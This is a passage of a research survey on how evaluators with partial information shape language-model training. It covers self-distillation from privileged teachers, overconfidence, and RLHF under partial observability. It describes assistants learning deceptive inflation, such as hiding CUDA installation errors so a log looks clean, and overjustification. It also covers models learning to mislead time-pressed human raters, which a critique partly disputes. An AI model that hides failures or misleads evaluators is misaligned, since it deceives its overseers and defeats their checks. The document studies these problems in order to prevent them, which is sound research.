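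Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, also let the teacher write the attempts that the student learns from. Their method, π-Distill, uses one set of weights for both teacher and student. The teacher learns to use the extra information to earn reward, with a penalty for straying too far from what the student would do. They designed the method for learning from commercial models whose actions are visible but whose reasoning is hidden. They tested it with an open model, DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, whose reasoning they could read, but gave π-Distill only information drawn from its actions. On two benchmarks for software agents, π-Distill outperformed a standard method that also had the full reasoning.

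Self-distillation is attractive because it gives feedback on every token and takes little compute. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, compared it with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. They trained Qwen3 models, which are open models from Alibaba, for 50 steps on the same problems. For the smallest model, self-distillation took 0.66 hours of GPU time and raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 34.0% to 38.0%, while GRPO took 114 hours and reached 37.1%. The largest model's accuracy, however, fell from 64.1% to 60.8% under self-distillation and to 63.4% under GRPO.

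A worked solution follows from the problem, so strictly speaking the student has no observation gap. The student lacks the result of a computation that it cannot complete in a single step, so it has to try ideas, check them and backtrack. Like listening at the doors, this deliberation takes effort and reveals the answer. A teacher who can see the solution can skip it.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found results that fit this account. They trained five reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, using a teacher that could see full solutions. All five scored lower after training on a test of 90 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each. The smallest drop was from 61.2% to 60.4%, and the largest was from 37.2% to 30.8%, a relative drop of 17%.

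Two comparisons suggest that the solution caused the loss of accuracy. A larger teacher without the solution raised the worst-hit model's accuracy to 39.2%, but the same teacher with the solution lowered it to 35.0%. When Kaur and colleagues turned off the chain of thought during training but left it on in the test, another model's accuracy barely changed, from 59.1% to 59.0%. The trained models did about as well as before, or better, when they had to answer briefly, but did worse when they had room for long reasoning.

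The teacher's probabilities suggest a mechanism. Kaur and colleagues counted "forks", positions where no next token had a probability of 25% or more. For one reasoning model, showing the teacher the solution reduced the median share of positions that were forks from 8.3% to 3.5%. It also led the teacher to discourage words such as "wait" and "maybe", and the trained students used fewer of them.

Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, confirm that a teacher with a solution discourages such words, but doubt that this explains the drops in performance. The teacher also discouraged these words in training that improved the student. When they relaxed the training loss at these words, the student's use of them barely changed.

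### What the solution contributed

An improvement over the base model does not show that the student learned anything from the solution. Zhang, Chow and colleagues collected 5,319 problems, each with six references that ranged from the bare answer to a complete reasoning trace. They also trained students whose teacher had no reference, or had the answer to another problem. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, answered directly in training and used its chain of thought in the test. After 100 steps its accuracy had risen by these amounts:

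| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 |
| The answer to another problem | 1.7 |
| The correct answer | 2.4 |
| A polished solution | 3.1 |
| A complete reasoning trace | 2.4 |

More than half of the largest gain therefore came without any reference. A teacher with no extra information could still help because its chain-of-thought mode was on and the student's was off. The polished solution added 1.3 points, and even this advantage was no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing six references. In a second model, the complete trace added 2.0 points after 50 steps, but by step 100 all trained versions had fallen below the base model.

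Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, call this transfer between a model's two modes "reasoning arbitrage". In their tests without a chain of thought, students whose teachers saw only the problem beat students whose teachers also saw the solution by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 percentage points at three model sizes. The 1.4-point difference could be due to chance.

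The teachers used the solution, which raised their accuracy from at most 3% to between 41% and 64% on problems that the base model had failed twelve times. But when judging unfinished answers, they flagged only 13% to 26% of those that already contained an error, even with the solution. They could reach the right answer without recognizing where the student had gone wrong, which is what the student most needs to learn from its attempt.

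If teacher and student use the same mode and see the same text, their probabilities are identical at the start and the student has nothing to learn. Any effect must then come from the text added for the teacher, though not necessarily from its meaning. Li and colleagues tested this with five models. When training covered only answers of up to 256 tokens, giving the teacher the correct solution raised average accuracy by 0.9 points and giving it an unrelated solution lowered accuracy by 0.7, so the content made a difference of 1.6 points. With answers of up to 1,024 tokens, both kinds of solution lowered accuracy by 1.0. One small model improved more with wrong answers (from 34.0% to 42.2%) than with correct ones (to 39.9%).

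Qiu and Agarwal tested a variant called Purified OPSD, which discounts the part of the teacher's signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the base model's own predictions. With the chain of thought on throughout, Purified OPSD ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above the base model, while the standard method ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below it. The extra information can therefore help, but much less than the teacher's own improvement would suggest.

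It is also unclear how much to show the teacher. In the experiments of Kaur and colleagues, the bare answer did less harm than a full solution when models had room to reason at length. Li and colleagues found the reverse, and the bare answer lowered scores by 3.7 to 5.0 points. Robert and Qader review a comparison in which a stronger model taught a weaker one. The student scored 59.5 on a test of general knowledge when the teacher saw the final answer, 63.0 when it saw no extra information, and 71.3 when it saw step-by-step hints. Hints may work better because they leave the teacher some reasoning to demonstrate, but these experiments differ in too many ways to rank the options.

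Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DOPD*, try to separate a stronger teacher's ability from its extra information. They show a hint to both teacher and student and compare the probabilities each assigns to tokens. Any remaining difference reflects ability, so their method relies most on the teacher at tokens where this difference is large. It beat ordinary distillation from a stronger teacher by an average of 7.5 points on eight language benchmarks. Another option is to keep the student's own success as a check, as ADVISOR does for robots. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) reports that adding a reward for this success to the teacher's feedback outperformed both distillation methods tested against it.

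### Learning to guess

The same averaging has raised a wider concern about labels. If an evaluator writes confident answers from facts that a model lacks, the model can match them only with definite, plausible answers, so it learns to guess. In the clinic, biopsy results teach a model, correctly, that 70% of shadows are malignant. But a language model usually picks its answer at random according to its probabilities, so it would write "malignant" for 70% of shadows and "benign" for the rest, without hedging. It would be wrong for 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of these patients, while a model that always wrote "malignant" would be wrong for 30%.

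*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a student can learn overconfidence from a teacher who sees the solution. The teacher is nearly always right and reports a confidence near 100%. The student copies this confidence along with the reasoning, although it is less likely to be right. These errors would average out if the extra information misled the teacher as often as it helped, but developers choose demonstrations and solutions because they help, so the average confidence is too high.

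Their experiments support only part of this. Self-distillation from expert demonstrations raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions from 31.0% to 49.1%, and its average stated confidence from 89.7% to 97.2%. Training with informed teachers raised stated confidence in all eight comparisons, which covered two models, two tasks and two training methods. But the models were already badly overconfident before training, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in every case because accuracy rose more.

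One reply is that the labels can take the model's ignorance into account. "Listen first" is the right instruction whichever door is right, so averaging leaves it intact. The same holds for "I don't know". Suppose the robot may also walk away and earn 0. If it believes with probability p that a door is right, opening that door is worth

10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

This is better than walking away only if p is above 91%, and better than taking a penalty of 1 to listen only if p is above 99%. The right label therefore depends on what the learner knows, so a teacher who looks only at the doors cannot supply it.

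Zhang, Peng and colleagues estimate p directly. They let the student attempt each question several times and use the share of correct answers as the confidence it should state. On the science questions, the student went from overconfident to underconfident, by 11.8 points with demonstrations and 3.3 points with feedback on its own attempts. A second model remained overconfident, by 8.1 and 22.7 points respectively. These results show that a model can learn to report doubt while it learns from a better-informed teacher, but the main form of the method needs questions with checkable answers.

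The best teacher for looking things up may be one that had to do it too. Penaloza and colleagues took their extra information from a stronger model that worked as a customer-service agent and had to retrieve each customer's details itself, so its records include the steps it took to find them. Models trained with these records also did well on seven sets of questions that required a search tool, a task outside their training. Those results measure success at the task, not whether the models searched when they were unsure and answered directly otherwise.

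## What evaluators teach when they see only part of the situation

Unlike the teachers in the last section, who knew more than the learner, a person who judges an AI assistant's work often knows less than the assistant. An example is the user who sees only a log of a software installation. Training on that user's ratings rewards the assistant for producing a good-looking log, whether or not the installation succeeded.

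Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shapes the behaviour of many language models. The model makes several attempts at a task, and a person picks the better attempt from each pair. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each attempt a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its attempts score highly. The usual mathematical account assumes that the person sees everything relevant about each attempt. Lang and colleagues, who introduced the installation example, worked out what happens when the person sees only part of it.

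### What training maximizes

Let s stand for a whole attempt, from its first state to its last. Its return G(s) is the sum of the rewards that the person would give its states if they could see them. In a standard model of choice, called Boltzmann rationality, a fully informed person prefers s to s′ with probability

σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and β measures how reliably the person picks the better attempt. At β = 1, they choose an attempt that is better by 1 in 73% of comparisons, and one that is better by 4 in 98%. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so enough comparisons reveal G up to a constant added to every attempt. The constant does not affect which behaviour is best.

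An evaluator with a partial view sees only O(s). Lang and colleagues assume that this evaluator forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each attempt that could lie behind the observation o, and then judges by the expected return

V(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s).

The evaluator prefers o to o′ with probability σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))). Standard RLHF takes no account of this belief. It looks for a return function G̃ that would explain the same choices by a fully informed person, so for every pair of attempts it needs

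σ(β(G̃(s) − G̃(s′))) = σ(β(V(O(s)) − V(O(s′)))).

Inverting σ on both sides gives G̃(s) − G̃(s′) = V(O(s)) − V(O(s′)). With s′ held fixed, G̃(s) equals V(O(s)) plus a constant. However many comparisons it receives, the reward model therefore learns the return as it appears to the evaluator,

G_obs(s) = V(O(s)).

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The person wants the policy with the highest J(π), the average of G over the attempts it produces, but training optimizes J_obs(π), the average of G_obs. The same problem affects direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

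### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can think too well or too badly of an attempt. Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

Write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for their averages over the attempts of a policy. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows

- **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs, so that it looks better while the evaluator overestimates it more;
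- **overjustification** if it has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J, so that it corrects the evaluator's pessimism but does worse at the task.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour each week. The student spends the whole hour reporting on the past week, when fifteen minutes would be enough, and leaves no time to plan the next one. This makes the meeting less useful, even though the adviser is better informed. Neither definition requires the learner to intend anything.

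The paper's main theorem assumes deterministic observations, meaning that a given state always produces the same observation, though different states may look alike. Let π* be a truly best policy that does not look best to the evaluator, and let π_obs be a policy that looks best but isn't. Compared with π*, π_obs must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is a piece of bookkeeping. For every attempt, E⁺ − E⁻ = G_obs − G, so for every policy

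Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Since π_obs looks better than π* and is worse, the right-hand side is larger for π_obs. Rearranging gives

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0.

At least one bracket must be positive. A positive first bracket means deceptive inflation, and a positive second one means overjustification. The two brackets sum to at least the true return lost, J(π*) − J(π_obs). For example, a policy that loses 10 points of true return can look best only if the evaluator's errors shift at least 10 points in its favour.

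The calculation works for any kind of observation, but the earlier step in the proof showing that RLHF learns G_obs requires deterministic observations. If the same attempt can produce different observations, the choice frequencies average over several values of σ, and inverting σ no longer gives the expected return.

### Two software installations

In the first of two examples, an assistant has installed graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics chips. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add an instruction that discards error messages, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 6.

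If the log mentions only the drivers, the assistant either stopped there, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of −5. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability h, this silent log looks worth 1 − 6h. With h at 50% and an even chance that the installation succeeds, the options compare as follows:

| After installing the drivers | True average return | Return as it appears |
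|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA normally | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training favors a policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. The evaluator suspects that a silent log may conceal a failure, but still estimates its return at −2, which is higher than the −4 for a visible failure. The estimate for a silent log is 1 − 6h, where h is the probability the evaluator gives to a concealed failure. Training stops favoring hiding only when this estimate falls below −4, which requires h to be above about 83%.

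Strong suspicion can also lead to the wrong policy. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the best policy is to stop. But at h = 90%, stopping looks worth −4.4, so training produces overjustification. It selects a normal installation, whose average return is −2.5, because failing openly looks better than stopping quietly. Standard RLHF would not select stopping at any value of h in this case. An installation with hidden errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it always looks better.

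In the second example, the assistant has installed the programming language Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. NumPy is worth 5 and a failed attempt costs 1. By default, the log reports failures but not successes. A "verbose" setting reports successes too, in a long printout that costs the reader 1. A silent log could therefore mean that NumPy is in place or that the assistant never tried to install it. The table measures each option from the true value of stopping, again with an even chance of success:

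| After installing Python | True gain | Apparent gain if the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success | Apparent gain at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with the verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting evaluator teaches the assistant to stop and take credit for work it has not done, while a sceptical one teaches it to produce printouts that nobody wants. The switch comes at 30% trust. The assistant does not learn to choose the default log, which is the best option, at any level of trust.

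Lang and colleagues tested these predictions with a simulated evaluator, varying the evaluator's belief and the size of the penalty. Standard RLHF switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted in the CUDA example, and matched the theory in all but four settings in the NumPy example. They then gave the training algorithm the evaluator's exact belief. The reward model still assigned rewards to states, but the algorithm used B to calculate how good each attempt would look to the evaluator under those rewards, and adjusted the rewards so that these apparent values fitted the evaluator's choices.

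| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Best choice | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the belief model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install normally | Hide errors | Hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop | Install normally | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Default log | Stop | Default log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Default log | Verbose log | Default log |

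The belief model corrected three of the four cases. It failed in the first, although it described the evaluator's blind spot perfectly.

### What a correct belief model leaves open

A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant arranged to hide errors. The evaluator's choices therefore determine only the average reward of the two cases, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each one is. The true reward is 10 in both. If the evaluator thinks them equally likely, rewards of 11 for success with hidden errors and 9 for ordinary success fit every comparison just as well. Under those rewards, hiding errors averages 3.5 and the normal installation averages 3, so an algorithm that happens to arrive at them learns to hide errors. The second CUDA case has the same weakness, and Lang and colleagues attribute its good result to luck.

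In a smaller example, two states look alike to the evaluator, who believes them equally likely. The evaluator expects a reward of 1 whether the states' rewards are (1, 1) or (3, −1), because (3 − 1)/2 is also 1. The feedback is therefore identical in both cases, and more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish them.

If the two look-alike states have true rewards of (1, 1) and the evaluator can recognize a third option worth 2, the third option is best. Standard RLHF chooses it because it gives both look-alike states a value of 1. An algorithm with a correct belief model might instead infer rewards of (3, −1), choose the first state and get a true reward of only 1. Lang and colleagues use a similar case to show that some reward functions consistent with the feedback are worse to optimize than G_obs.

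To describe the ambiguity in general, let Γ be the operation that adds up the rewards of states into returns for whole attempts. Its image, im Γ, contains every return function that some set of rewards could produce. Let B now also stand for the operation that turns returns into the evaluator's expectation at each observation. Its kernel, ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's belief at every observation. The ambiguity is the overlap,

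ker B ∩ im Γ,

which contains the changes that some rewards could produce and that the evaluator's choices could never reveal. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function gives the same feedback as G exactly when it equals G + G′ + c, where G′ belongs to the ambiguity and c is a constant. In the small example, G′ = (2, −2).

The NumPy example shows why im Γ matters. Its silent log also fits two outcomes, but no ambiguity remains, because other logs share some of the same states. The evaluator can see the penalty for a failed attempt when the assistant tries to install NumPy without Python. Removing that penalty from the return of a failed attempt after Python gives the value of stopping after Python. The value of the silent log, together with the evaluator's known belief, then determines the value of a quiet success.

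### When an added observation helps

In the small example, an observation that separates the two states removes the ambiguity. At β = 1, an evaluator who can tell the states apart chooses each option half the time if the rewards are (1, 1), but chooses the first option 98% of the time if they are (3, −1).

The new observation does not have to be reliable. Suppose a sensor is right about the state two times in three, and the evaluator trusts it to that degree. If the rewards are (3, −1), the evaluator expects 5/3 after one reading and 1/3 after the other. If they are (1, 1), the evaluator expects 1 after either reading. The evaluator's choices therefore differ between the two cases, and an algorithm that knows the evaluator's belief can recover the true rewards. Lang and colleagues work through a similar case and show that the algorithm does not need to know which reading the evaluator saw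 each time, provided it knows how often the sensor errs. They also give an example in which timing helps distinguish two hidden states that look the same. The states tend to last for different lengths of time, so the evaluator's belief depends on how long the wait is.

The theorem suggests a general test for an added observation, if training keeps the old comparisons and the evaluator can compare the new observations with the old ones:

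1. Take a change G′ that the existing feedback cannot reveal. The new observation reveals it if G′ no longer averages to zero under the evaluator's belief.
2. Check whether G and G + G′ recommend different policies. If they do not, ruling out G′ has no effect on behaviour.

The second step corresponds to the blood test that was informative but never changed the best diagnosis. If only G′ = 0 remains after the first step, the feedback determines the return up to the constant.

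Standard RLHF has no belief model, so it needs a different test. An added observation helps standard RLHF if the policy that then looks best is better than the one that looked best before. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the log flagged every hidden CUDA failure but still did not show how the assistant had achieved a success. Hiding errors would then appear to be worth 3, its true value, and standard RLHF would choose the normal installation. An algorithm with a belief model still couldn't distinguish the two kinds of success, and could still learn to hide errors. A log that recorded every command would solve both problems.

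### Modelling the blind spot or removing it

If the evaluator sees every relevant fact and interprets it correctly, G_obs equals G and standard RLHF has the right objective. This approach requires collecting those facts and giving the evaluator time to study them, but it avoids having to describe what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues also mention a compromise that supplements many easily obtained judgments based on partial information with a few based on full information, which are harder to obtain.

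Modelling the evaluator's blind spot does not change what the evaluator sees, and it demands more of the designers. They need to know what the evaluator could see, what the evaluator would conclude from each observation, and what happened in each attempt. Evaluators also differ in their beliefs. Even if the designers know all this, the method is safe only if the remaining ambiguity does no harm.

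The belief model will never be exactly right. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity and the belief error is small enough, the error in the inferred return is at most proportional to the belief error. But the constant of proportionality can be large when the feedback is nearly ambiguous.

In the NumPy example, a small error in the assumed probability can lead to the wrong choice. An evaluator who gives a quiet success a probability of 10% values the silent log at 0.5 above stopping. Dividing 0.5 by 10% recovers the true value of NumPy, 5, but a designer who assumes 15% gets 3.3. The default log then seems to gain only about 1.2 on average, less than the 1.5 of the verbose log, so training favors the verbose log, which is the mistake the belief model was meant to prevent. The same happens with any assumed probability above 12.5%. If the evaluator's true figure is 90%, no assumed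 probability leads to the wrong choice, because the silent log then carries much more information about the value of success.

People also do not assign probabilities to every possible sequence of states in a computer system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces these beliefs with a list of features that the evaluator cares about. Each attempt has a true strength for each feature, and the evaluator forms a belief about each strength from what they observe. They score the attempt by multiplying each believed strength by the value they place on that feature and adding the results. The ambiguity disappears if weighted sums of the lists of believed strengths can reproduce the list of true strengths for every possible attempt.

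In one example, an evaluator scores pieces of code for four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One valid piece contains a vulnerability, but the evaluator misses it and sees none in the other pieces. The scores therefore don't reflect how much the evaluator dislikes vulnerabilities, and a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits the feedback perfectly.

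Lang and Forré then add a piece of code that is like the one with the missed vulnerability, except that the evaluator notices the vulnerability in it. The difference between the two scores is therefore the value that the evaluator places on a vulnerability. The evaluator still misses the original vulnerability, but the algorithm can now mark that code down. This works only if the training system can detect the vulnerability that the evaluator missed.

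Prior knowledge can sometimes replace an observation. Lang and Forré describe a two-by-two grid containing a hand and a button, inspired by a simulated robot hand that misled its raters. The evaluator sees the grid from below and cannot tell how high the hand is. Without further assumptions, a reward for pressing the button in one arrangement could cancel a penalty for pressing it in the mirror image. If the designers know that only pressing can earn a reward, and that rotating or reflecting the scene does not change its value, the feedback determines the return.

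The belief model also doesn't have to match the evaluator's mind exactly. Lang and Forré prove that a different model is enough if it "covers" the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model can. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, any rewards that fit the feedback give the correct return. A broader model is more likely to cover the true one, but it has at least as much ambiguity. They suggest building covering models from the internal features of large pretrained models but have not yet tested this.

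Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that belief models of this kind need hand-specified beliefs, which do not carry over to open-ended tasks. They instead try to give the evaluator the missing information. A monitor model reads the full record of what an agent did and reports any deception. A verifier then checks the report against the record, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. In tests on role-playing, search and shopping tasks, this approach reduced deception more than the strongest alternatives they tried. It avoids modeling beliefs but depends on a complete record and a verifier that can judge that record.

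### How much depends on the assumptions

Real people are not Boltzmann-rational, because they misjudge probabilities and their choices depend on more than expected return. Lang and colleagues regard the assumption as optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those found under it. They also give an example in which standard RLHF fails however the evaluator chooses. A learner can aim for state a, b or c, where c is the best, but b and c look the same to the evaluator. Aiming for c occasionally leads to a by accident. If the evaluator's choices favour the shared appearance of b and c, the learner aims for b, which produces that appearance every time. If they favour a, the learner aims for a, so it never has a reason to prefer c.

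The assumption of fixed beliefs matters more. Suppose the evaluator in the first CUDA case knows that the assistant always hides errors. When a log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator can then infer that a failure was hidden, so it values hiding errors at the true 3 and prefers the normal installation. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J whenever the evaluator knows the policy and the environment completely and reasons perfectly, even if it observes none of the individual attempts.

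No real evaluator knows a changing policy that well, but people who catch an assistant hiding errors do become more suspicious, which the model with fixed beliefs leaves out. Greater suspicion would solve only part of the problem. In the CUDA example, the assistant stops hiding errors once suspicion passes 83%, but it still attempts installations that will probably fail.

Other simplifications make the evaluator's position look better than it is. In the model, observations depend only on the state of the environment. But many assistants also write the report that the evaluator reads, and can misdescribe their work directly.

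The theorem also compares policies that are optimal after unlimited feedback, so it shows which behaviour training rewards but not how often a real model will learn it. As evidence beyond their simulations, Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which people had limited time to check a language model's answers.

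## More time, better tools and known outcomes for evaluators

An evaluator can miss a failed software installation for three reasons. The log may record the failure on line 3,000 of 5,000, and the evaluator may not have time to find it. The log may contain a success message even though nobody has run a program on the graphics chip, in which case the evaluator needs a tool, such as a test program. Or the installation may work today and break when the operating system next updates, so the evaluator has to wait for the failure or rely on a prediction.

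The theory of partial feedback treats these cases alike because in each one a good attempt and a bad one look the same to the evaluator. But a remedy for one case may not work for another. More time to read a log does not help an evaluator find information that the log omits, and a test program may pass today even if next month's update will break the installation.

### Evaluators with three minutes or ten

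*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people under time pressure judged language models before and after reinforcement learning. In a reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes with the passage and the argument. In a programming task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Someone with more time could have found the facts the evaluators lacked, because the correct answers for the passages came from three to five readers without a time limit, and an average of 34 tests per problem determined whether a program was correct.

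| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, model built for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The evaluators did not put in less effort. They used the full three minutes for reading, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540). Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. After training, the model's wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator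 wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs may explain much of this result. In the reading task, the reward model was given only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the story, it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained was given stories cut so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

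Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the first setting in the table, with full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming model.

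The reward model in the reading experiment therefore had an observation gap that extra time for the human evaluators could not have closed. The experiment is only weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. The criticism does not affect the simpler finding that people with the whole passage and three minutes approved more than 40% of wrong answers even before the reinforcement learning.

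### What extra time buys

Wen and colleagues kept their time limits fixed, so their experiment cannot show how much a longer review would have helped. Patent offices provide some evidence, because an examiner who gets a promotion also gets fewer hours for each application. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research which found that examiners then search less and grant more patents, and that the patents they grant are less often valid. The paper describes the constraint with a simple inequality. If V items need review, each needs L hours, and C hours are available, then a thorough review of everything requires

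V × L ≤ C.

An office with 200 applications that need 20 hours each has 4,000 hours of work. If its examiners have only 3,000 hours, they can do 75% of that work, so they have to skip some applications or rush all of them.

More time does not always help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked people without specialist training to judge GPT-4's answers to questions about surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and GPT-4 was right on 75%. In the first study, 192 people questioned the model for a median of seven minutes per question, without outside sources, and reached 71% accuracy. In the second, 106 people read the model's answer and then researched each of 48 questions online for about 20 minutes. They reached 73% to 74%, still no better than if they had accepted every answer. Their confidence in the model's answers rose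 after the research even when the answers were wrong.

Besides the difference in time, the second study used more committed participants and a different procedure. But its results make it unlikely that lack of time was the only problem. Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing the model's answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study. Much of the missing information was therefore available to someone who knew how to look for it. A list of research questions written by GPT-4 did not help, and experts judged that only about 40% of its suggestions would have led a non-expert in a useful direction.

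Expecting few errors can also lead a reviewer to check less. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked briefs for wrong figures and could look up lines in the source material at a stated cost. When told that 3% of briefs contained errors, although the real rate was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went through with a wrong figure. None did when it knew the real rate. Across the experiment, the reviewer corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing it. All 16 errors that remained were in reviews where it had not looked up such a line. The study is small and covers one reviewer model.

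Those errors were easy to recognize once the evidence was in view, but others are not. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who checked annotations suggested by an AI system. They took an average of 55 seconds whether they were right or wrong, and their accuracy was only 31% on errors that required a conceptual understanding of the annotation rules. Extra time would do little to help annotators who misunderstand those rules.

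When evaluators have trouble finding the relevant information, directing them to the right page can work better than giving them more time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking court cases in which the defendant has not responded. The assistant cites the documents that bear on each legal requirement but adds no facts to the case file. People who used it made 62% fewer errors about the balance of a written-off debt and 48% fewer about the debtor's address, and their reviews took 24% to 34% less time.

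### Many quick labels or a few thorough ones

Thorough review takes a lot of time. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of research papers, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. A project with a fixed number of reviewer hours has to choose between many hasty judgments and a few careful ones, or find a good mix of the two.

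Suppose that 30% of an assistant's installations fail. A quick look at the log takes one minute and reveals two thirds of the failures, so it suggests a failure rate of 20%. A thorough check takes ten minutes and finds every failure. A mixed strategy takes quick looks at a random sample and then thoroughly checks some of the logs that looked clean. If v is the share of visible failures and h is the share of clean-looking logs that hide one, the estimated failure rate is

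v + (1 − v)h = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30%.

The table gives the typical error of each strategy in percentage points, which combines its systematic error with the luck of the sample.

| Strategy | 100 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Quick looks only | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| Thorough checks only | 14.5 | 4.6 |
| 30% of the time on quick looks, 70% on thorough checks | 11.9 | 3.8 |

Quick looks are the best choice when an evaluator has 100 minutes, because that is only enough time for ten thorough checks, which is too few. But quick looks all miss the same kind of failure, so doing ten times as many hardly improves the estimate, and they become the worst choice when the evaluator has 1,000 minutes.

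Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found a similar pattern when they trained a model first on weak labels and then on good ones. They priced weak labels at $0.10 each and good ones at $1.

| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

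A budget of $257 with 90% weak labels buys roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, so a little over half of the money goes to the good labels. At that budget, accuracy also rose from 77% to 79% when Mallen and Belrose bought good labels for the examples the model was least certain about after training on weak labels. Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a broad test of knowledge, 16 examples were enough to get high accuracy from GPT-4o-mini.

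These results may overstate how well cheap labels work where evaluators have an observation gap. The cheap labels came from a small model that was given all the same text, so its errors reflect limited ability. A stronger model can sometimes get the right answer despite such errors, because it already has some idea of what the answer is. If cheap labels are wrong because a log omits a failure, the errors are consistent, and a model that sees the failure can learn exactly which failures its evaluators miss.

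Thorough checks can also establish when quick ones are good enough. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n random checks find no errors is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 300 clean checks. *Counting the Bandages* applies this rule to 140 clean briefs and gets an upper limit of 2.1% on the error rate, but notes that this limit is optimistic because the briefs came from only 20 sets of documents.

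### Tools that add information and tools that add computation

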